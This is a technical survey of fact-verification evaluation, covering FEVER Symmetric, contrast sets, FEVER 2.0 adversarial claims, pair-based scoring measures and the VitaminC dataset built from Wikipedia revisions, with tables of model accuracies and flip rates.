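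The new texts are also unlike ordinary FEVER data, since people wrote them to fit a puzzle. The results of Schmaltz and Beam suggest that the new evidence causes most of the difficulty. Their BERT-based verifier was right on 60.8% of the generated pairs overall, which breaks down as follows:

| Type of generated pair | Number of pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New claim, original evidence | 239 | 81.6% |
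| Either claim, new evidence | 478 | 50.4% |

Schmaltz and Beam note that some of the new evidence changes what kind of thing the subject is, for example by turning a television show into a music album. This may confuse a model that has already learned what the subject is. They also suspect that editing Wikipedia sentences in isolation leaves subtle traces that distinguish them from the training sentences.

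This is hard to separate from reliance on shortcuts. The new evidence usually contradicts the facts, so a verifier that relies on what it has memorized will tend to get these pairs wrong, as will one that relies on claim wording. The human check shows that people could follow the new texts, but an unfamiliar style may affect models more than people. A useful control would be to rewrite the evidence by hand without changing its verdict. If accuracy fell on those pairs too, the rewriting itself would be part of the problem.

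Schmaltz and Beam provide some indirect evidence on whether odd text causes the failures. Their model produces distances that indicate how well a claim, its evidence and the predicted verdict match. They kept only the predictions with distances below the average for correct predictions in training. This left 204 of the 478 pairs with new evidence, with 66.2% accuracy, and 139 of the 239 pairs with original evidence, with 89.9% accuracy. So the failures are partly concentrated in pairs that the model matches poorly, as one would expect if odd text caused them. But a gap of almost 24 points remains among the better matches.

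The test also leaves out the verdict "not enough information". The researchers say that such cases are easy to generate, so they focused on the other two verdicts. Even if that's true, the test can't show whether a verifier recognises inadequate evidence. It can also penalise a strict verifier, which would have good reason to answer "not enough information" for the sentence about the Los Angeles gang but would be marked wrong.

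Finally, the set is small. If the 717 generated pairs were independent, an accuracy of 58.3% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.6 points. This is only a rough guide, because the pairs come from only 239 sets and share texts within each set. Drops of 23 to 28 points are far too large to be sampling noise, but differences of two or three points between training methods could be.

### Two versions of the test

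Schuster, Shah and colleagues have released two versions of the dataset they built. They used version 0.1 in the paper. Version 0.2 includes new cases and has a development set of 708 pairs and a test set of 712, so that other researchers can tune their methods on one and test on the other. These sizes are consistent with 177 and 178 complete sets of four.

Models score higher on version 0.2 than on version 0.1. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) tested the same BERT model on both and got 57.9% on version 0.1 and 64.4% on version 0.2. Schmaltz and Beam's verifier went from 60.8% to 70.8%. Schmaltz and Beam attribute the rise to the original FEVER pairs in the newer version, and the figures from Utama and colleagues support this. Their BERT model scored 85.8% on the ordinary development set. If it got 57.9% right on the three new pairs in each set and 85.8% on the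 original pair, its average would be 64.9%, close to the 64.4% they found. The original pairs can therefore explain the rise without the new cases being easier or the model judging evidence any better on them.

Results on the two versions therefore can't be compared directly. A score of 64% is no better than ordinary BERT's on version 0.2, but about six points better on version 0.1.

Another difference is that some researchers train on the development set in version 0.2. *ProoFVer* (2021) fine-tunes its verifier, which builds a proof for its verdict, on the symmetric development set before testing it on the 712 test pairs. A verifier trained this way has seen examples of the hand-written evidence, unlike one trained only on FEVER.

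Exposure to those examples can raise test accuracy considerably. In one experiment, Schmaltz and Beam added the symmetric development pairs to a database of labelled examples without retraining their model. For each test pair with altered evidence, they replaced the model's verdict with the label of the most similar development pair. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 52.5% to 67.1%, and overall accuracy from 70.8% to 78.1%. These are not ordinary test scores, because the procedure needs to know which evidence has been changed, but they show that the development pairs carry useful information about the test pairs.

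Scores vary even for ordinary BERT on what appears to be the same version:

| Source of the BERT score | Accuracy on version 0.1 |
|---|---|
| *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* | 58.3% |
| Utama and colleagues | 57.9% ± 1.1 |
| Schuster and colleagues, repeated runs | 57.5% ± 1.6 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.5% |
| *Learning from others' mistakes* | 55.1% ± 1.5 |

The last two sources compare their scores with results on version 0.1, so they presumably used it too. The ranges are standard deviations over repeated training runs. Schuster and colleagues trained the model five times with different random seeds because the small test set made results vary between runs and machines. The highest and lowest scores in the table differ by more than three points, about as much as some training methods gain. A method's improvement is therefore easier to trust when the researchers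 reporting it also trained the baseline several times and used the same version of the test set.

Figures copied from one paper to another can be attributed to the wrong method. *Learning from others' mistakes* lists a symmetric score of 57.46% and a development score of 85.85% beside the name of a debiasing method, but Schuster and colleagues report those figures for BERT with ordinary training.

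### Claims without their evidence

Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, compare ways of summarising BERT's internal representation of a sentence for use by a simple classifier. They use FEVER Symmetric as a negative control, a test on which their method should do no better than chance. Their version has 316 items, each a single claim with a label and no evidence.

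In a symmetric set, each claim appears with both labels, *supports* and *refutes*, so a model that sees only the claim will score at chance. If each claim has only one label, this is no longer guaranteed. For example, if the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers always has the label *refutes*, and the claim that he did always has *supports*, a model can get both right by checking for the word "not".

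Konior and colleagues found explicit negations in only 22 of the 316 claims in the sample. Most paired claims differ in a noun or a date, such as a founding year of 1971 or 1991. A detector that relied on negation alone had an AUC of 0.543. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Konior and colleagues say that the dataset came without an index of pairs, so they matched claims by their words. For each claim, they found the most similar claim with the opposite label, and accepted the match if the words found in both claims made up at least 60% of all the words found in either. This gave 114 pairs and left 88 claims unmatched. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. A threshold of 40% would have matched 292 claims, and one of 70% only 168.

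A better way to group the pairs into sets is by their identifiers, which requires no threshold. According to Schuster and colleagues, each original pair keeps its FEVER identifier, and each new pair has the same identifier with a suffix ending in 2, 3 or 4. Pairs whose identifiers match once the suffix is removed should therefore belong to the same set.

Grouping matters for the results as well. Konior and colleagues split the claims into five parts, trained their classifiers on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each part. Under this procedure, a claim's near-twin is in the training data about four times out of five, but with the opposite label. A classifier that treats similar sentences alike will then tend to give the wrong answer. Konior and colleagues use this to explain why their two baseline methods did worse than chance:

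| Method | All claims (AUC) | Matched claims | Unmatched claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of BERT's word representations | 0.425 | 0.357 | 0.601 |
| BERT's single summary representation | 0.402 | 0.332 | 0.594 |
| Their new method | 0.509 | 0.445 | 0.662 |

They interpret the new method's overall score of about 0.51 as the expected result for a negative control. But the method scored below chance on the matched claims and well above it on the unmatched ones, so the overall score looks more like two opposite effects cancelling out than an absence of usable clues. Keeping each set together when splitting the data would prevent the reversal on matched claims. Restoring the chance-level guarantee would also require including every claim twice, once with each verdict.

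## Contrast sets and scoring by pair

Symmetric sets of four are hard to write, because two claims and two evidence texts have to make sense in every combination. A *contrast set* has a looser design, in which an expert takes an item from an ordinary test set and makes small changes to it, usually ones that change the correct answer. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method and applied it to ten datasets, for tasks ranging from grammatical parsing to judging film reviews.

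Their definition starts from the *decision boundary* of a task, which divides all possible inputs according to the correct answer. Take an original item *x* and some measure *d* of the distance between texts. The boundary near *x* is the set of all inputs *x′* within a small distance ε, together with their correct answers *y′*:

{ (*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε }

A contrast set is any sample from this set, typically with *y′* different from the answer for *x*. Gardner and colleagues had no good formula for the distance *d*, so they let experts judge which texts were close enough. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

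The edits are small so that any wording that gave away the original answer stays in place while the correct answer changes. A model that relies on that wording will then repeat its old answer. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can handle the edits an expert chose and still fail on similar ones.

### One pair, four uses

Three other kinds of altered data resemble contrast sets. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, includes a FEVER example that can illustrate all four. The claim is that Philip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. According to the evidence, Peter Yates directed it and D'Antoni produced it, so the verdict is *refutes*.

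| Kind of data | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|
| Contrast set | An expert swaps the two names in the evidence, which makes the verdict *supports*, and adds the new pair to the test set. |
| Symmetric set of four | The writer also adds the claim that Yates directed the film, and combines both claims with both versions of the evidence. |
| Counterfactually augmented training data | Someone makes the same swap, but the new pair goes into the training set. |
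| Adversarial example | An attacker tries rewordings such as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" and keeps one that a particular verifier gets wrong. |

The name swap is a useful edit because both versions of the evidence contain the same words. A model that only counts words shared with the claim will give both the same verdict.

Counterfactually augmented data can consist of the same texts as a contrast set but has a different purpose. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label applied. They used the edited texts mainly for training (covered in a later section), but also for testing. BERT trained on ordinary SNLI pairs lost more than 30 points on pairs with an edited premise.

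Adversarial examples are harder to separate from the rest because researchers use the term in different ways. Gardner and colleagues call them almost the opposite of contrast sets, since the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one. Researchers in fact verification use the term more loosely. Some of the attacks on the *Bullitt* claim insert "not", which reverses the verdict, and Liu and colleagues' survey classes the pairs in FEVER Symmetric as an attack. A clearer distinction is whether a model's failures determined which items went into the test. Gardner and colleagues avoided selecting items this way because it would tie the test to the quirks of one model. FEVER Symmetric falls in between, since it started from pairs that NSMN had judged correctly, but the new texts were written to fit the design.

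### FEVER 2.0 as an adversarial test

The second FEVER competition, in 2019, openly set out to find model failures. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes three roles: builders made verification systems, breakers wrote claims to defeat them, and fixers repaired the systems. Breakers could test samples of 50 claims on eight systems twice a day and see the scores before submitting up to 1,000 claims.

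The organisers rated each set of claims by its *potency*, which is the systems' average shortfall from a perfect score multiplied by the share of claims that were grammatical and correctly labelled. The winning team's claims had a potency of 66.83% and a correct share of 84.81%, which implies an average shortfall of about 79%. The eight systems therefore averaged about 21% on these claims, whereas their scores on the ordinary test set ranged from 27% to 68%.

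These scores require correct evidence as well as the right verdict, so they don't isolate how well a system judges evidence. On nine paraphrased claims, the systems gave the right verdict 43% of the time on average, but none found the right evidence for any claim. Some attacks also tested reasoning rather than shortcuts. On 38 claims that required chaining comparisons of regions' sizes, the systems gave the right verdict 16% of the time on average.

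An adversarial set may also become easier as models change, because it was designed to fool particular systems. In 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten open-weight language models selected evidence for 93 FEVER 2.0 claims, and the models' accuracy ranged from 60.2% to 79.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because the models didn't have to search all of Wikipedia. The claims don't come in matched pairs, so neither set of scores shows how often a model changes its verdict when the evidence changes.

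### Four measures and how they relate

Matched pairs make it possible to score more than single items:

- *Item accuracy* is the share of all claim-evidence pairs that the model judges correctly.
- *Pair accuracy* is the share of contrastive pairs in which it gets both verdicts right. Here a contrastive pair is two items that differ by an edit and have opposite correct verdicts.
- *Flip rate* is the share of contrastive pairs in which its verdict changes, whether or not it is right.
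- *Whole-set accuracy* is the share of symmetric sets in which it gets all four verdicts right.

With only two possible verdicts, item accuracy and flip rate together determine pair accuracy. Let *b* be the share of contrastive pairs with both verdicts right, *o* the share with exactly one right, and *w* the share with both wrong. Then:

*b* + *o* + *w* = 1

Item accuracy is *A* = *b* + *o*/2, because a pair with one right verdict contributes half its items. Replacing *o* with 1 − *b* − *w* gives:

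*b* − *w* = 2*A* − 1

The model's verdict changes only if it gets both items right or both wrong, so the flip rate is *F* = *b* + *w*. Adding the two equations and halving gives pair accuracy:

*b* = (*F* + 2*A* − 1) / 2

Suppose a verifier has an item accuracy of 0.80 and a flip rate of 0.70. Its pair accuracy is (0.70 + 1.60 − 1) / 2 = 0.65. Both verdicts are wrong in 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05 of pairs, and exactly one is right in the remaining 0.30. The flip rate alone does not separate the pairs with both verdicts wrong from those with both right, because it counts changes in either direction, so a model that got every verdict backwards would have a flip rate of 100%.

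The formula fails when the model can also answer "not enough information", because a changed verdict no longer means that both answers are right or both wrong. Suppose a model answers *supports* correctly for one item in every pair and "not enough information" for the other. Its item accuracy is 0.50 and its flip rate is 1, so the formula gives a pair accuracy of 0.50, but the true value is zero. The ten models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested ended with "not enough information" on 8% to 38% of the claims labelled *supports* or *refutes*, partly because automatic checks overrode some verdicts. The equation *b* − *w* = 2*A* − 1 still holds, so it is safer to report item accuracy with the share of pairs where both answers are wrong than with the flip rate.

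### What simple models score

The table below gives the scores of some simple models on complete symmetric sets. Each contrastive pair is one claim with two evidence texts. Unless stated otherwise, the models answer only *supports* or *refutes*.

| Model | Item accuracy | Flip rate | Pair accuracy | Whole-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidence-only | 50% | 0–100% | 0–50% | 0% |
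| Additive, at its best | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Random, two verdicts | 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Random, three verdicts | 33.3% | 66.7% | 11.1% | 1.2% |

An evidence-only model can have a high flip rate because the evidence changes. If it gives the two texts different verdicts, it gives those same verdicts for both claims, so it gets both right for one claim and both wrong for the other. This limits its pair accuracy to 50%. An additive model never gets all four verdicts right either, so whole-set accuracy is the strictest measure here and the only one on which claim-only, evidence-only and additive models all score zero.

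Incomplete sets give less protection against models that use only the claim or only the evidence. If a test consists only of single claims with two evidence texts each, and every refuting text contains an odd phrase, an evidence-only model can get every pair right. If the evidence stays fixed and the claim changes, an evidence-only model gets no pairs right, but a claim-only model might get all of them. Builders of such tests should therefore also run a model that sees only the text they edited.

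### Pair scores in practice

Gardner and colleagues found large gaps between ordinary accuracy and *consistency*, their name for the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. These are four of their ten results:

| Dataset | Average edits per set | Ordinary test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
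| NLVR2, statements about two images | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| IMDb, film reviews | 1 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM, arguments for or against a claim | 1 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |

The models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were strong for 2020, so the results are now of historical interest. The edited items weren't much harder for people. On IMDb, researchers who hadn't written the edits scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones.

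Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency follows from how consistency is calculated. IMDb has two labels and one edit per set, and the average of its accuracies on ordinary and edited items is 89.0%. If the ordinary test accuracy also holds for the reviews that the experts edited, consistency must be between 78.0% (2 × 0.89 − 1) and 84.2%, the accuracy on edited items. The observed 77.8% is practically the minimum, so consistency adds little to the main finding, which is the fall in accuracy from 93.8% to 84.2%. On NLVR2, consistency is much lower partly because the model usually has to get three items right.

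Pair scores are more informative when item accuracy is close to chance. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open-weight language models on clinical notes. Each pair was a correct note and a version with an error in one sentence, and the models saw one note at a time. Thirteen of the 15 had an average pair accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing on balanced data. The lowest, Gemma 3-4B, flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes but accepted 7.2% of the correct ones, and judged both notes correctly in 4.6% of pairs. It still ranked among the top three models on one of the English test sets by F1, a common score that rewards finding errors.

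However, a model can have a pair accuracy below 25% without doing worse than guessing. MedGemma 27B got 23.1% of pairs right, with accuracies of 61.2% on faulty notes and 56.0% on correct ones. By the equations above, it got both notes wrong in only about 6% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. It gave the two notes different answers in about 29% of pairs, and both answers were right in about four in five of those. The model could tell some notes apart but usually gave both the same answer. These estimates are rough because the figures are averages over several test sets.

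The 15 models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters, and stronger models do better. On the one test set where Zhang and Beheshti tried GPT-5 mini, it got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15. *OmniHalluc-L* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models accept a true claim about a long video and reject a slightly altered one. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both right in 76.54% of 1,800 pairs, and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct in 41.55%. Both claims are about the same video, so a model that sees only the claims could still score above zero. The researchers had people check the claims for shortcuts that would allow this. On the Hindi-English misogyny test in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a strong language model came close to the maximum pair score, while simpler classifiers reached at most 0.82.

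*Lost with a Map* (2026) gives an extreme example of what item accuracy can hide. Its pairs test whether a model picks the value that is currently valid in a conversation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.434 on item accuracy but only 0.027 on pair accuracy. It therefore got exactly one item right in about 81% of pairs, much as a model would if it kept choosing the same candidate.

None of these four tests checks written claims against written evidence. VitaminC, the subject of the next section, provides flip rates for that task.

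### What makes a pair valid

A low pair score is meaningful only if the edits work as intended. Kaushik and colleagues told their workers to make sure the new label applied, keep the text coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. Three other people then checked each label for the SNLI edits. When their vote wasn't unanimous, the researchers decided the case themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data.

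The need for checking is greater when software makes the edits. In the study with the *Bullitt* example, Thorne and colleagues inspected about 100 claims from each method:

| Source of the claims | Grammatical and correctly labelled |
|---|---|
| Unaltered FEVER claims | 97.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 89.5% |
| Paraphrasing rules found by testing a model | 50.0–62.5% |
| Synonyms and machine translation | 34.0% |

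Faulty claims can easily look like difficult ones. The synonym method lowered the systems' scores the most before the researchers adjusted for faulty claims, but it ranked last afterwards.

Label errors also lower pair accuracy more than item accuracy. People agreed with 94% of the labels they checked in FEVER Symmetric. If the other 6% are wrong and no two of them fall in the same pair or set, a perfect verifier would score 94% by item, 88% by pair and 76% by whole set.

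A common fault, as in the Tim Roth set, is an edit that removes the support for a claim without refuting it. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, labelled *refutes* because the film is listed in the evidence as science fiction. Their model predicted "not enough information", which seems reasonable, since a film can be both. Swapping a genre, nationality or profession often fails to reverse the verdict for the same reason. Changing a date of birth or the winner of a match is safer, because only one answer can be true.

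Using language models to check the pairs brings a different risk. If the checking models and the tested models make the same mistakes, the check removes the pairs that the tested models would get wrong. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using datasets with 12 to 20 human judgements per pair. The same could happen with claims and evidence, so people need to check at least a sample.

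### How small an edit has to be

Changing as little as possible makes it easier to tell why a model's verdict changed, but counting changed words is a poor way to measure the size of a change. If the claim is that a bridge opened before 1990, changing the opening date in the evidence from 1989 to 1999 reverses the verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph about the architect doesn't affect it. Measures of similarity in meaning have the same weakness. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares numerical representations of the original and edited texts, and such a measure may well rate 1989 and 1999 as almost the same.

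They call an edit valid if it changes a model's prediction, and they use the flip rate to grade the method that produced the edits. In a contrast set, an edit has to change the correct verdict, so the flip rate helps grade the model instead.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) shows that the size of an edit can matter little. The researchers altered the instructions for 50 programming problems. After they deleted what they put at 90% of the text, 85% of the models' programs still passed the original tests, largely because a descriptive function name revealed the task. Swapping one word, such as "max" for "min", changed the task, but only 54% of the programs then failed the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova count those failures as adapting to the new task. Some of the programs may simply have been wrong, so this measure is ambiguous in the same way as the flip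 rate.

A better test of minimality is to undo each part of an edit in turn. A change is unnecessary if the verdict stays reversed without it. By this standard, a long edit can be minimal if the evidence states the same fact in several places. A text also rarely has just one minimal edit. When two of Kaushik's workers edited the same film review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 41.6% in the shortest reviews.

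Very small edits can make a test narrow. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that such edits produce simplistic changes, and allows larger ones to get more natural and varied text. A test can include both small and large edits. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to alter evidence either by replacing key names and other entities or by rewriting its meaning more broadly. Reporting results separately for each kind of edit shows whether a model handles only one of them.

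Larger edits make it more likely that a model reacts to something other than the fact in question. A control edit of similar size that doesn't change the correct verdict can reveal this. In the *Bullitt* evidence, changing the year from 1968 to 1969 should not affect the verdict on a claim about the director. If a verifier changes its verdict about as often after this edit as after a change to the director's name, its flip rate reflects instability more than use of the evidence.

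## Contrastive evidence from Wikipedia revisions

Writing contrastive evidence by hand is slow, but Wikipedia's editors often change facts in sentences, and the site keeps the old versions. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, two of whom had also worked on FEVER Symmetric, used these revisions to build the VitaminC dataset, presented in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*.

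One example comes from the Wikipedia article on Beaverton, Oregon, where an edit in January 2010 changed the city's population from 86,205 to 91,757. The old sentence refutes the claim "More than 90K people live in Beaverton", and the new one supports it. The sentences differ only in that figure, and neither contains the number in the claim, so a verifier has to compare quantities.

Real edits can also introduce inconsistencies. Both versions describe the population as "almost 14% more" than the 2000 census figure of 76,129. That is roughly right for the old number, but the new one is about 20.5% higher than the census figure. The inconsistency doesn't affect the claim about 90,000 people, but a claim about the city's growth would have no clear verdict.

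### Finding the edits that change a fact

The researchers started with the 5,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles as of January 2020. They added the articles these linked to, about 100 per article on average, and every article in FEVER. For each article, they collected up to 500 of the most recent revisions. In May 2020 they added all articles related to COVID-19, along with their 41,000 revisions. The full collection contained about 200 million revisions, and the researchers stored each modified sentence before and after the edit.

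Many edits only correct grammar, wording or formatting. The researchers counted an edit as factual if someone could write a claim that one version supports and the other does not. Changing the total sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 to 5.264 million counts as factual. Changing "more stringent actions" to "more drastic actions" in a sentence about quarantines in China does not, and neither does listing deaths before recoveries instead of after them.

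People could not check every edited sentence, so the researchers trained a BERT classifier on a small labelled set to select the sentences most likely to contain a factual change. Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and found that 107,056 (35%) changed a fact. Nobody examined the sentences that the classifier ranked lower, so VitaminC probably favours changes that are easy to recognise, such as a new number. Recognising factual edits is difficult even with much more training data. The best classifier later trained on the finished annotations had a macro-F1 of 83%, compared with 64% for a rule based only on how much of the sentence had changed.

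### Writing two opposed claims

A group of 70 native English speakers wrote and reviewed the claims. Where possible, they wrote two for each edit, one that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and one for which the reverse holds. For the Prius edit, the claims and verdicts are:

| | Old sentence: 4.7 million sold, 66.8% of Toyota's sales | New sentence: 5.264 million sold, 65.4% of Toyota's sales |
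|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 million sold, representing over 65.5% of sales | supports | refutes |
| More than 5 million sold, representing less than 65.5% of sales | refutes | supports |

This is a symmetric set of four, except that a Wikipedia editor made the change to the evidence. A weakness of the example is that both numbers change together, so a model can get all four verdicts right by checking only one of them.

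Annotators avoided copying exact phrases and values where they could, so that supporting evidence would not share many more words with the claim than refuting evidence does. If an edit only added or removed a fact, they wrote a single claim. They used the label "not enough information" when one of the sentences did not explicitly contradict the claim.

The edits produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. The researchers also added 163,180 synthetic pairs, for which people invented the change to the evidence:

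| Part of VitaminC | Supports | Refutes | Not enough information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real edits | 163,272 | 93,161 | 69,291 | 325,724 |
| Synthetic edits | 81,590 | 81,590 | 0 | 163,180 |

### Contrastive but not fully balanced

In the real part, each claim comes with two nearly identical sentences. One supports the claim, and the other either refutes it or does not settle it. Almost exactly half the pairs have the verdict *supports*, which fits this design. The other half is split between the other two verdicts, so *refutes* makes up only 29% of the pairs.

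The evidence is less balanced than the claims. If every claim occurs with both versions of its sentence, there are about 162,900 claims for 107,056 edits, so about 52% of the edits have two claims. In the other edits, each sentence occurs with one claim and has one verdict. An evidence-only model could in principle get all of those pairs right, for instance by noticing that the more detailed sentence tends to be the supporting one. For edits with two claims, it could get at most half of the pairs right. Its accuracy over the whole real part is therefore at most about 66%, compared with 50% for complete symmetric sets. A trained model might score far below this limit.

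Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found the same imbalance. Of their 2,000 validation claims, 1,196 had both supporting and refuting evidence, 803 had only supporting evidence, and one had only refuting evidence. When scoring verdicts, they left out the claims with both, because no single verdict is right for them. On the remaining 804, a program that always answered *supports* would be right 99.9% of the time. A test of two opposite verdicts therefore has to select the claims that have both kinds of evidence.

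### The synthetic part

Real edits mostly concern facts that change often or that people get wrong. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), about 47% of the real edits in VitaminC change a number. A model trained on such data could learn to compare case counts and sales figures but still fail to detect changes in evidence on other subjects.

The researchers made the synthetic pairs to cover such subjects, using the method behind FEVER Symmetric. Annotators edited the evidence for a FEVER claim to reverse the verdict, then wrote a second claim, so that pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gave a set of four pairs. For example, the contrasting evidence for a FEVER claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks is fictional. The total of 163,180 pairs corresponds to 40,795 sets.

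The synthetic part is better balanced than the real part, but it is less natural and has no "not enough information" cases. It also closely resembles the symmetric test set, which matters for the training results below. The researchers kept all pairs from one Wikipedia article in the same split, and they followed FEVER's split for articles that occur in both datasets.

### Checks on the labels and claims

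Agreement between annotators was 0.7065 (Fleiss kappa), slightly higher than FEVER's 0.68. At that level, two annotators would agree on about 82% of pairs if the sample had the same mix of verdicts as the real part. The remaining disagreement is a lot for a dataset meant to test small differences. Some of it is probably about whether a sentence refutes a claim or merely fails to support it, which was also unclear in several pairs from FEVER and FEVER Symmetric.

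The claim-only model scored 50% on the real part. As in symmetric sets, the pairing practically guarantees that such a model scores no more than 50%, however the claims are worded. Certain phrases in a claim might still indicate whether the sentence that doesn't support it refutes it or leaves it open, but a model could not use them to beat 50%. The result therefore confirms that the pairing works, but not that the annotators avoided give-away phrases.

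### What training on VitaminC changed

The researchers trained two sizes of ALBERT, a variant of BERT with fewer parameters because its layers share them. The table gives accuracy in percent on several test sets, followed by the flip rate, which is the share of contrastive pairs on which the verdict changes. The adversarial set consists of supported and refuted claims from FEVER 2.0 with the correct evidence.

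| Model | Training data | FEVER | VitaminC real | VitaminC synthetic | Symmetric | Adversarial | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | FEVER | 95.07 | 54.78 | 79.18 | 81.18 | 62.01 | 55.53 |
| ALBERT-base | VitaminC | 74.56 | 86.16 | 89.78 | 90.17 | 71.41 | 84.11 |
| ALBERT-base | Both | 94.24 | 86.26 | 91.05 | 91.57 | 68.80 | 85.89 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | FEVER | 96.47 | 58.56 | 84.22 | 87.08 | 72.58 | 64.59 |
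| ALBERT-xlarge | VitaminC | 75.99 | 88.64 | 93.84 | 94.80 | 82.51 | 89.57 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | Both | 96.05 | 88.87 | 94.01 | 94.80 | 80.94 | 90.94 |

Adding VitaminC to the FEVER training data raised the flip rate by 30 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger one, and lowered accuracy on ordinary FEVER by less than a point. The models still needed the FEVER training data, since they got only about 75% of FEVER right after training on VitaminC alone.

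The FEVER-trained models did surprisingly badly on the real edits. The smaller one scored 54.78%, barely above the 50.2% it would have got by always answering *supports*. Part of the reason may be that the researchers, like Thorne and Vlachos, paired FEVER's "not enough information" claims with a random sentence from a related article. In VitaminC, the sentence paired with such a claim is usually on exactly the right subject but lacks one detail. A model that has learned to give this verdict when the evidence seems off-topic will miss these cases, which make up 21% of the real test pairs. The same mismatch could explain some of the loss in the other direction, from VitaminC to FEVER.

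The flip rates show how often a model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when the original evidence was replaced with contrasting evidence. They also give a rough upper limit on accuracy with the contrasting evidence. The larger FEVER-trained model changed its verdict on 64.59% of the claims. If it judged about 96.5% of them correctly with the original evidence, as it did on FEVER generally, it could have been right on at most about 68% with the contrasting evidence. That total adds the 64.59% where the verdict changed to the 3.5% where the first verdict was already wrong. The limit for the smaller model is about 60%.

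### A larger model without special training

The larger ALBERT model reached 87.08% on the symmetric test set after ordinary training on FEVER. All the symmetric scores in the table correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 712, so they almost certainly come from the version 0.2 test set. On that version, Utama and colleagues' BERT model scored 64.4%.

Both FEVER-trained ALBERT models scored above 75%, the highest accuracy an additive model can reach on complete sets of four. They must therefore have compared the two texts in some way, though perhaps only by looking for shared words. The larger model scored 87.08%, which means it made about 0.52 errors per set on average. Even if every error fell in a different set, it would have got all four verdicts right in about 48% of the sets.

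This weakens the idea that a model trained on FEVER will inevitably rely on its give-away phrases, since the phrases were still in the training data and still predicted the verdicts. A model that starts out better at judging how sentences relate may learn more easily from the evidence, and so depend less on phrases like "did not". The NLI results fit this explanation. After training only on MNLI, the larger model scored 78.65% on the symmetric set and the smaller one 72.89%.

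It is hard to say how much of this is due to size and how much to pretraining. Going from ALBERT-base to ALBERT-xlarge, with the same training data, raised the symmetric score by 5.9 points. ALBERT-base scored almost 17 points higher than BERT, although it has fewer parameters. The researchers found that ALBERT's more compact design improved robustness, but the two models were also pretrained differently. The teams also seem to have prepared FEVER differently, since ALBERT-base scored 95% on it and the BERT model about 86%. Even the 5.9-point gain is larger than the roughly three points BERT gained from the re-weighting method in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, so a debiasing method needs to be compared with a stronger ordinary model as well as with an untreated version of the same model.

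The larger model also looks more dependable by its symmetric score than by its flip rate. The symmetric score averages over four kinds of pair, including original FEVER pairs and new claims with original evidence, which Schmaltz and Beam found much easier than pairs with new evidence. The flip rate measures how often a model changes its verdict when the evidence for a familiar claim changes, and the larger model kept its verdict more than a third of the time.

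### Whether contrast caused the gains

The simplest alternative explanation is that the models had more data. VitaminC has over 370,000 training pairs, so combining it with FEVER greatly enlarges the training set. But the researchers also tried adding MNLI, which lacks this contrastive design, and it helped much less:

| Change from training on FEVER alone, in points | Symmetric | Adversarial | Flip rate |
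|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, adding MNLI | +4.5 | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| ALBERT-base, adding VitaminC | +10.4 | +6.8 | +30.4 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, adding MNLI | +2.7 | −2.6 | +5.9 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, adding VitaminC | +7.7 | +8.4 | +26.4 |

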